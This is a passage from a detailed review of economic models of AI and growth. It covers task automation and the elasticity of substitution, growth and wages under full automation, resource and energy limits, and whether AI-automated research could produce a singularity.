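If people improve by 0.5% a year and total output grows by 3%, halving the automation rate reduces Φ to about 0.57 and eventual growth to 1.3% a year. Raising σ to 0.5 instead increases Φ to 1.3, and growth explodes. The simulation is therefore much more useful for identifying what could delay an explosion than for predicting whether one will happen.

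### Baumol's cost disease

The path on which people always do some tasks is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay still has to rise along with pay elsewhere, or they will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, as do teaching, nursing and other work where productivity rises slowly.

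When σ is below 1, this process also slows growth across the whole economy. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks whose costs fall by 4% a year relative to the rest, and σ is 0.5. These tasks add 2 percentage points to annual growth at first. Their productivity keeps rising at the same rate, but after 50 years they make up only 26% of spending and add about 1 point. After a century they make up 11% and add less than half a point.

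Growth can avoid this limit if machines keep taking over new tasks, which is how Jones and Tonetti explain the steady growth since 1950. As machines improved, the tasks they already did took up a smaller share of spending, while newly automated tasks added to the machines' share. Growth speeds up only if automation adds to that share faster than improvement shrinks it.

### Evidence for the elasticity

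Nobody has a good direct estimate of σ for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues survey this literature and arrive at an elasticity of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young 0.4 to 0.5. When wages rise, firms can give more tasks to machines and can also change how much of each task they use. σ measures only the second response, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on it. If the upper limit is 0.3, Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 is too high, but Oberfield and Raval's estimates allow it.

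Spending on computers is also consistent with a σ below 1. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, so if σ were above 1, computers should have taken a growing share of income. Their share in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, but then fell to 3.0%. These figures come from data published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres. A lasting rise in this share would be a sign that AI can replace other inputs more easily than earlier computers could.

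Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI tried to measure substitution more directly, using the switch to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. He estimated that about 34% of tasks could be done remotely and considered values of σ from 0.5 to 10. If AI increased the remote workforce a thousandfold, output would rise 1.5- to 3-fold with σ at 0.5 and 300-fold with σ at 10.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives good reasons to distrust the high value. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, and government stimulus supported output at the same time. The low value is also poorly supported, since it comes from a rough guess about how people in developing countries substitute between food and other goods. Some studies of production find much lower elasticities. Atalay's estimates of how easily US industries switch between the materials and services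 they buy are close to zero, and Baqaee and Farhi use 0.001 for this kind of substitution in their main model.

The comment also shows that an elasticity estimated correctly from small changes can be badly wrong for large ones. In an economy of accountants and bricklayers, both kinds of firm might need some remote work and some on-site work, with neither able to replace one type of work with the other. Customers, however, switch easily between accounting and bricklaying. When remote work first becomes cheap, they buy more accounting, which uses more of it, and less bricklaying, so remote work seems to replace on-site work very easily. Once most spending has moved to accounting, the accounting firms run short of on-site work. In one example, the elasticity starts at about 10, yet output never rises above roughly 2.3 times its starting level.

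This example is a reason to distrust high estimates, but low estimates have a similar problem. A firm may not respond to a 5% price change, but it has a reason to redesign its whole business if it can get a task done for almost nothing. For forecasts of a decade or so, a range of about 0.2 to 0.5 fits the evidence best. For forecasts over several decades, trying 0.75 as well would show how much successful reorganisation could add.

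### Can firms reorganise around the bottlenecks?

Reorganisation matters even within a single job. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* points out that a software developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings. If coding takes 40% of the developer's time, doubling its speed saves 20% of the working day. To save more, the firm would have to change how it reviews code or hold fewer meetings.

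Jones and Tonetti's model allows for some of this. It treats tilling the soil as one permanent task, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A new way of doing an old task counts as higher productivity. But the AI tool's list leaves out tasks that firms have stopped doing entirely, so the estimated automation rate could miss one of the main ways reorganisation removes bottlenecks.

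Such changes can take decades, as they did when factories switched to electricity. Radiology is a more recent case. Jones notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 against training any more radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

Firms have also had about 40 years to reorganise around computers, yet computers' share of income fell. This is the best evidence that reorganisation does not remove bottlenecks. It is less convincing for AI that can do whole jobs, because spreadsheets could never take over the surrounding work, such as checking what they were for.

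### Coey's criticisms

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's method for measuring past automation but doubts that it can predict the effects of AI. In their model, a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks, but Coey expects companies to direct research towards the tasks that limit production, because that research is the most profitable. The best reply is that companies have always had this incentive, so the historical automation rate already includes their response to it. But AI may make the response faster, and the incentive gets stronger as spending concentrates on the remaining human tasks.

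Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish AI research from other research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a model that makes this distinction. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti's historical rate gives reason to doubt that it will.

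Another suggestion is to add digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, with their numbers depending on investment in AI rather than on population growth. This would change less than it seems to, because capital in the model can already do any task for which it is cheap enough, and a digital worker is a form of capital. Adding millions of digital workers is therefore equivalent to automating the tasks they can do. If those are only cognitive tasks, the weak-link formula still limits the gain.

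Coey's objection that people and AI often do a task together is harder to answer. An AI assistant may help an electrician work faster without taking over any complete task. Economists could divide the job into smaller tasks, some for the electrician and some for the AI, but σ would then refer to different tasks, and past estimates of it might not apply. AI could also make each researcher's effort more productive, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. Their computer-industry simulation shows what a faster rate of improvement would do, but it keeps σ and the difficulty of finding new ideas the same. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

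### The Bayesian Investor's criticism

The blog Bayesian Investor makes a simpler objection, that people will stop being the weak links much sooner than Jones thinks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year. On this view σ hardly matters, because human labour can't be a bottleneck once machines do all the necessary work.

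The logic is sound for human labour, and in Jones and Tonetti's own model growth explodes once machines do every task. But σ would still affect how much the slowest machine tasks hold back the rest. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the remaining limits, and a low σ makes an energy shortage more damaging.

The prediction about robots is weaker. It rests mainly on the rapid rise in AI's time horizons, which METR measures largely on software tasks, and Bayesian Investor assumes that the trend extends to physical work. The blog considers robot software nearly good enough and attributes the remaining delay to hardware, while Binder thinks the hardware is good enough but still lacks an adequate controller. Both expect fast progress, but their reasons contradict each other. Even if a capable robot appears in 2030, manufacturers will need years to build tens of millions of units.

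For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2040, machines would have to take over an average of 17% of the remaining human tasks every year. That is ten times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for the US economy since 1950, and four times the rate in the computer industry. Their data end in 2023 at the latest, so the estimates don't rule out a later jump. A forecaster who expects one should look for it first in cognitive tasks AI can already do, and then separately in physical work.

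## Projecting an economy in which machines can do all work

If machines take over the last tasks done by people, the number of workers no longer limits output. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can build more machines, and a short formula gives a first estimate of the growth rate.

### Growth when capital can replace labour

In most growth models, each addition of capital to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the last. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its first few ovens, but nobody has time to use the fiftieth. In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines and buildings raises output by only 26%, so output per dollar of capital falls by 37%.

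Capital also wears out. Suppose an economy has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Investment adds 6.7% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 1.7%. But output grows by only a third as much, so each dollar of capital produces less and less output. Once the economy has $4 of capital for every $1 of output, all investment goes to replacing what wears out and growth stops, with output just 15% above its starting level. Real economies have kept growing because new technology makes workers more productive.

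If machines can do every job, the bakery can buy robot bakers along with its ovens. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so output per unit of capital doesn't fall. Capital grows each year by what the economy invests minus what wears out, and output grows at the same rate:

growth = investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With the figures above, growth is 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.05 = 1.7% a year. Full automation alone therefore lets this economy keep growing without new technology, but only slowly. If the economy instead invests 40% of its output and gets $1 of output from every $2 of capital, growth is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 15% a year.

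| Share of output invested | $0.33 of output per $1 of capital | $0.50 | $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 15% | 35% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% | 55% |

Output per unit of capital could rise if robots and chips became cheaper or faster, or if firms ran their equipment for more hours a week. A factory that operates 40 hours a week uses its machines less than a quarter of the time, and robot workers could run it day and night. Longer operating hours would add little to the output from houses and roads, which make up much of the capital stock.

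Each of these improvements raises the growth rate once. Growth keeps accelerating only if output per unit of capital keeps rising. In the 15% example, if this ratio rose by 2% a year, growth would reach 19% after ten years and 28% after 25. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect the ratio to rise. Companies now gain most from technology that makes scarce labour more productive, but once machines can replace labour, companies would gain more from improving the machines.

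### Where the forecasts get their growth rates

Three papers on full automation show how much projections depend on their assumptions. Trammell and Korinek (revised September 2025) survey many models. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate one economy in detail. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long run of an economy that depends on computing power, or compute.

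| | Growth | Wages | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek, production automated | Rises sharply | Flat, rising or falling | Capital easily replaces labour across the economy |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | Fall by about two thirds | People invest over half of output, and a worker produces no more than a unit of capital |
| Restrepo | Same as the growth of compute | Settle at the value of the compute that could replace the worker | Compute grows without limit and nothing else is scarce |

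Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly increase growth even if people still did all the research. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is enough, so machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people. Most evidence puts the elasticity at 1 or below today. They make an exception for economies that invest very little or whose machines reproduce slowly. This exception matters because, as the 1.7% example shows, it would cover an economy with ordinary rates of investment and output per unit of capital.

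They also describe an unusual case in which machines can build other machines but people are still needed to produce consumer goods. If workers in consumer industries keep two thirds of the income and capital gets the other third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. For example, if capital grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5%.

Full automation may also arrive without a breakthrough in robot costs. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs ten times as much as a worker. If wages rise by 2% a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after 116 years. If its cost also falls by 5% a year, this takes 32 years.

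Korinek and Suh's 18% comes mainly from an assumption about saving. Their model has households choose how much to invest, and once machines can do everything, growth settles at

(output per unit of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / η.

The discount rate measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later. η measures how much they prefer steady consumption to giving some up now for more later. With Korinek and Suh's values, growth is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18%. To achieve this, households must invest 56% of output, since 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 18%.

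| Assumption | Long-run growth | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh's values | 18% | 56% |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | 19% | 58% |
| Output per unit of capital of 1/3 instead of 1/2 | 10% | 59% |
| η of 4 instead of 2 | 9% | 38% |
| Investment stays at its starting share | 3% | 26% |

The model starts with growth of 2% a year, output per unit of capital of 0.46 and investment of about 26% of output. Automation raises output per unit of capital only slightly, to 0.5. If households kept investing the same share of output, growth would rise to about 3%. Almost all the acceleration therefore comes from households, which more than double the share they invest because capital keeps earning a high return. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year regardless of the assumed date of full automation, which affects only the timing.

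Restrepo's model has no investment decision. It assumes that AI can do any work, including physical work, with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, which means that growth can't continue without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of it. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, and output becomes

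Y = A × (compute + the compute that could replace all workers),

where A is the output from one unit of compute. This is the version for an economy in which all work is a bottleneck. As compute grows, the workers' part becomes negligible and output grows at the same rate as compute. If compute grows by 20% a year, so eventually does output.

The growth rate is therefore an input to this model. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing at its past pace. The annual improvement in processor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, doubling compute would require doubling spending on it. A forecaster would then need the investment formula again to work out how fast an economy could do that.

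Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. The total computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the number of virtual workers would take seven years to match the world workforce of about 3.5 billion, even if such software existed at the start.

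### Wages after full automation

While automation is incomplete, wages often rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI reduces labour's share once the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds 1, but reduces wages only at elasticities above existing estimates.

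Neither result covers an economy in which machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage falls by 64%, from the 1.40 implied by the starting values to 0.5. At first, people earn more than machines because only people can do certain tasks. Once machines can do those tasks too, a worker and a unit of capital do the same work and earn the same.

Wages can begin to fall well before machines can do every task. As automation advances, firms spread their machines over more tasks and crowd their workers into fewer. Eventually some workers are more productive if they return to automated tasks alongside the machines, and from then on every worker's wage equals the return on a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital per worker and σ is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest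 point when machines can do 91%.

Building more capital delays this by making workers scarce again. If harder tasks never run out, wages in the model keep rising as long as machines take over no more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate is 1.7%. In another simulation, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse within a few years, but they start to recover around year nine because some tasks still need people. Under full automation, the collapse would be permanent.

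The 64% figure is much less certain than the mechanism. Korinek and Suh assume that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive at any task both can do. Trammell and Korinek show that other assumptions would fit today's data equally well but give a different wage after full automation. The data can't identify the right assumption because machines do not yet compete with people at every task.

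In Restrepo's model, wages depend on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000 a year, assuming that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A worker who could be replaced at that cost could earn no more than $15,000 a year. Restrepo cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which would raise the limit to between $150,000 and $15 million at the same prices. Cheaper chips would lower these limits, and greater demand for compute could raise them.

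In the July 2025 draft of the chapter, Restrepo argues that total wages must end up higher than they were before AGI. Suppose some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much there as they did before. They would stay in the AI economy only if they earned at least that much. The argument fails if both economies need the same scarce resource, such as land.

This result seems to conflict with Korinek and Suh's only because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh compare it with one where each worker already benefits from a large stock of machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with no machines would earn 0.5, the same as the wage after full automation. Both models therefore allow wages to fall below today's level. Thompson and colleagues also criticize Restrepo's starting point, because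 the change that matters to workers now starts from partial automation.

Trammell and Korinek's survey includes more favourable outcomes. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages end up unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain overall, although those in the most similar jobs may lose. Wages can still fall if robots become so productive that investors buy robots instead of equipment for people.

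The speed of the fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects gradual changes, because firms automate each kind of work only when they can afford to. If compute is plentiful but AI still lacks certain abilities, wages in an occupation could drop suddenly when a new system learns to do its work. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of gradual and sudden changes.

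Most income would go to the owners of machines. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the share of income going to physical capital, including compute and robots, to rise towards 100%. Ownership of capital is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the US figures are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. Average income could therefore rise enormously while people without capital became poorer.

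### Limits on output and causes of delay

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as growth above 30% a year. Some constraints limit how large the economy can get, some only delay growth, and the willingness to invest affects the growth rate directly. We can calculate how long the economy could grow at 30% a year before reaching the limits on its size.

| Constraint | What it does | Room for output to grow | Years at 30% growth |
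|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up land | Limits the level | 67-fold | 16 |
| Energy from sunlight | Limits the level | 5,000-fold | 32 |
| Demand for human services | Limits the level | 8- to 89-fold | 8 to 17 |
| Regulation | Mostly delays | – | – |
| Slow construction and automation | Delays | – | – |
| Willingness to invest | Sets the growth rate | – | – |

About 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. If the economy continues to need as much built-up land per unit of output as it does now, building on all habitable land would let output grow about 67-fold. Taller buildings would raise this limit, and keeping farms and forests would lower it.

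Scarce resources can also slow growth before they run out. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5%. If that share stays at 5% and machines can do all work, a 1% increase in capital raises output by 0.95%. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate, g, so

g = technology growth + 0.95 × g, which gives g = technology growth / 0.05.

Technology growth of 0.8% a year, the US TFP figure for 2025, would therefore support output growth of 16%. Output growth would be 8% with a resource share of 10%, and 4% with a share of 20%. In a similar model by Korinek and Suh, output eventually stagnates because they assume a fixed resource and no improvement in technology. With a resource share of 10%, wages in their slow-automation scenario peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines.

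Even without better technology, a small resource share slows growth only gradually. In the earlier 15% example, a share of 5% would reduce growth to about 9% by the time capital had grown a thousandfold. All these figures assume the resource share stays constant. If the economy can't easily replace land or minerals with other inputs, the resource share will rise as machines become plentiful, and output will eventually grow only as fast as people find ways to use fewer resources. Studies of energy find that substitution is difficult in the short run and becomes easier over time.

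**Energy.** Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. Solar power could support a much smaller increase in energy use than that, because panels capture only part of the light and would not cover all land and ocean. A 1,000-fold increase would still allow 26 years of 30% annual growth. The time needed to build power stations delays growth but does not limit how large the economy can eventually become.

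**Human services.** People may keep paying for human carers, priests and athletes even if machines could do the same work. This is the weak-link problem again, caused by consumers' preferences. If people insist on human labour for 25% of what they consume and σ is 1/3, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating everything else would raise output eightfold. If the share is 5%, output would rise 89-fold. An eightfold increase within eight years would count as explosive growth, but over 20 years it would average only 11% a year.

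If displaced workers stayed idle instead of moving into human services, the eightfold gain would be only twofold. Erdil and Besiroglu think a σ of about 0.7 is more realistic for consumers, which would make the gains far larger. Restrepo doubts that people would keep the preference if they could choose between a human therapist and a far better AI one. If they did keep it, it would also protect wages, since people would spend a growing share of their income on work that only other people could do.

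**Regulation.** Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a ban would have to hold worldwide for decades while the potential gains kept increasing. They point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home between the 1780s and 1840s, despite banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. This is good evidence that technology crosses borders, but weaker evidence that governments can't restrict its use at home, as many have done with nuclear power. A 30-year delay would also make a forecast of explosive growth by 2050 wrong. If a country permanently required human judges or doctors, the requirement would limit output, as with human services.

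**Slow construction and automation.** Factories take time to build, and robots may lag well behind software. If full automation eventually raises output 10,000-fold, growth would average 12% a year over 80 years, or 30% a year over 35. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the transition to take 30 to 40 years at most. They expect growth to be fastest near the end, because the last tasks to be automated hold back the rest. Construction delays have a smaller effect in their calculations, unless investment takes much longer to adjust than the rest of the economy. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, so explosive growth would require building capital about three times as fast.

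**Saving and investment.** Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much an economy would have to invest for growth to reach 30% a year without better technology. The answer depends on the cost of a machine that does one person's work:

| Cost of a machine worker | Share of output the economy must invest |
|---|---|
| $7,500 | 12% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $30,000 | 32% |
| $60,000 | 53% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

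Erdil and Besiroglu use $15,000 and conclude that a normal Western investment rate of 20% would be enough. But $15,000 is the cost of a year of computing, and the formula requires the purchase price of a machine that lasts several years. Their figures for a chip and its electricity over three years imply about $37,500, which would require an investment rate of 38%. The calculation also ignores wear. If 30% of machines and other capital wore out each year, the required rate would double to 76%, before adding the cost of robots. Falling chip prices would lower the required rate. Erdil and Besiroglu report that these prices halve about every two and a half years, so after five years the rate would be about 29%, including replacements.

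It is hard to predict whether people would invest that much. Higher returns encourage saving, but expecting to be much richer soon gives people less reason to save. Income would shift towards owners of capital, who today save more than wage earners, although retired owners might spend it. Some East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output. Korinek and Suh's 56% would require people to cut consumption by about 40% at first. With growth of 18% a year, consumption would take about three years to return to its old level.

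Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, yet they put the chance of such growth this century, if AI can do nearly all work, at only about 50%. Several unlikely objections can add up to a large risk. If five independent objections each had a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all five were wrong would be only 33%. They expect the objections to be right or wrong together, partly because several depend on σ, and this correlation makes it more likely that none of them applies. Their estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and it assumes near-complete automation, so a forecaster still has to multiply it by the probability of such automation.

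## Projecting growth when AI does the research

The growth rates in the previous section come mostly from building more machines. If AI also does research, the machines improve as well, and better AI can do more research. This loop could keep speeding up progress, or it could fade out because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

### The ideas equation

Economists usually describe research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which lasting growth needs ever more research effort. Its central equation is

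growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. λ measures the returns to added effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once technology has doubled.

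For technology to grow at a steady rate, added effort has to offset the rising difficulty exactly:

λ × growth of research effort = β × growth of technology

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated β on this basis in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7% a year, reaching 18 times its level in the early 1970s. With λ set at 1, β is about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. Each doubling of technology therefore makes further progress 15% harder in chips, but almost nine times as hard in the whole economy. Forecasts of the effects of automated research depend heavily on whether AI research is more like chip research or research across the economy.

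### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and A measures how efficiently that software uses computer chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into the ideas equation and finds that the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

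This is the equation Roodman fitted to world output, with λ − β in place of B. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows. In the table, g is 50% a year, compounded continuously.

| λ − β | Years until A is 10 times higher | Years until A is 1,000 times higher | Years until A is infinite |
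|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 14 | Never |
| −0.1 | 5.2 | 20 | Never |
| −0.5 | 8.6 | 122 | Never |

Gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 lead to opposite long-run outcomes, but their first tenfold improvements arrive only a year apart. The timing of that first improvement depends more on the initial growth rate than on whether the model ends in a singularity. Halving the initial growth rate from 50% to 25% would double every number of years in the table.

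Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β because it equals the growth of technology divided by the growth of research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) collect estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. They conclude that r for AI software is around 1, possibly slightly higher.

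The ratio helps to predict whether growth will accelerate, but not when. With r at 1.2 and initial growth of 50%, A becomes infinite after 12 years if λ is 1 and after 24 years if λ is 0.5.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single r leaves out half of the problem, because AI has to both become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and learn the remaining ones. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli therefore estimates two ratios, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates without extra chips or human researchers.

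Tadepalli estimates that AI software gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading labs grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. Research tasks vary in length, and each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a ratio of 3.45. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise it to about 4.1, but that makes little difference while efficiency is the tighter limit.

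The efficiency figure is very uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli's 95% interval for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on efficiency would therefore improve the forecast more than better data on everything else in the model.

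*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates what share of their AI researchers AI companies would have to divert from improving AI to other work, such as safety, to prevent a singularity. If r is about 1.4, they would have to divert 47% once AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% once it is a thousand times as capable. Growth would then be exponential at a steady rate, but diverting a constant share would only delay the singularity.

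### Feedback between fields of research

AI software is only one of the technologies that AI could improve. The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues has a network of research sectors, linked by a technological feedback loop in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better software can help design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Automation strengthens this economic loop because buying chips to run AI researchers is much faster than training human researchers.

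Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In the simplest version of this condition, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also use, the values of r for all the fields in the loop must add up to more than 1. Two fields with an r of 0.6 each can therefore produce explosive growth together, even though growth would fizzle out in either one alone.

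This helps explain how full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere can produce a singularity within six years in the simulation. Suppose r is 0.9 for software and 4 for chip design, so that software alone falls short of the threshold of 1. If AI does 5% of chip research and σ is 1, chip design adds 5% of 4, or 0.2, and the total rises to 1.1. With σ below 1, the 95% that people still do would gradually reduce this contribution, unless AI kept taking over more of it. The result therefore holds under bottlenecks only when automation advances quickly.

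Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in each loop:

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance if this loop runs alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Around 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip design | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

They describe the work as a rough research note, and their odds ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The 65% odds for chip design are low for an r of 4 because some experts think current chips are approaching physical limits. The loops run at very different speeds. AI can change its own software in days, but a better chip needs new designs, new equipment and often a new factory. Adding up the r's shows that growth would eventually accelerate, but a forecaster still has to estimate how long each loop takes.

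### Why two models with a shared author disagree

Anton Korinek is an author of both the model in which a singularity occurs within six years and the three Anthropic scenarios. Yet in those scenarios, AI's effect on research makes the stock of ideas only 0.07%, 0.20% and 0.61% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

Both models start from the ideas equation but differ mainly in what determines research effort. Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives a given share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP by 32% in the extreme scenario, research effort also rises by 32%. In the other model, research effort grows with AI technology itself, which can improve many times over in a few years.

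The scenarios also leave out the effect of new ideas on AI itself. New ideas make people more productive, but AI's future abilities are set in advance. The scenarios use a β of 2.86, based on Bloom and colleagues' work on the whole economy. With β that high, 32% more research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, and most of that gain would take decades.

A larger example shows how quickly diminishing returns set in. Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 1.67% a year, as in the scenarios without AI, and research effort suddenly becomes ten times as large as it would have been. With λ at 1 and β at 2.86, growth jumps to 16.7% a year, then falls to half of that within two and a half years and to under 4% after ten. The stock of ideas ends up 2.2 times as large as it would have been. Even a tenfold increase in research therefore raises the stock of ideas without raising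 its long-run growth rate, unless the new ideas keep adding to research effort.

Korinek and colleagues say their estimates for research are probably a lower bound. They also note that the savings they assume for each task can already include the gains from AI improving itself. Adding a software explosion to the extreme scenario may therefore count the same progress twice. Up to 2030, it is simpler to represent faster AI research by assuming that AI's abilities improve faster. Over longer periods, leaving out AI's effect on its own progress is much harder to justify, because AI's abilities in 2045 would depend on how much research AI had done by then.

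### Tasks and experiments that slow research down

Research also has weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link formula to a lab with a fixed budget that it can move between tasks. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) A third of the lab's spending goes on machines, buildings and other non-labour inputs, and σ is 0.5. The table shows how much faster research could go if AI became infinitely good at some of the work.

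| Work at which AI or other machines become infinitely productive | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what non-labour inputs do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything non-labour inputs do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of what people do now | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of what people do now | 225 times |

The share of human tasks that AI can take over matters far more than how well it does them. To make research ten times faster, AI has to take over at least roughly half of researchers' tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 80%, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now.

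The figure of 225 holds only if telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive. If AI did 90% of the human work but half of the non-labour inputs stayed as they are, the same formula would still give a speed-up of about 18 times. But that speed-up would apply to only one field, and Benjamin Jones points out that slow progress in some fields limits the economic benefit of fast progress in others. The speed-ups would also fade as ideas get harder to find.

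A σ of 0.5 is the median estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, all of which had a σ below 1. The study looked at how the contributions of people in research teams combine, so its estimates may not apply to AI. But past improvements in tools also suggest that σ is below 1. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, greatly improved one part of drug research, but companies still have to test drugs in cells, animals and people.

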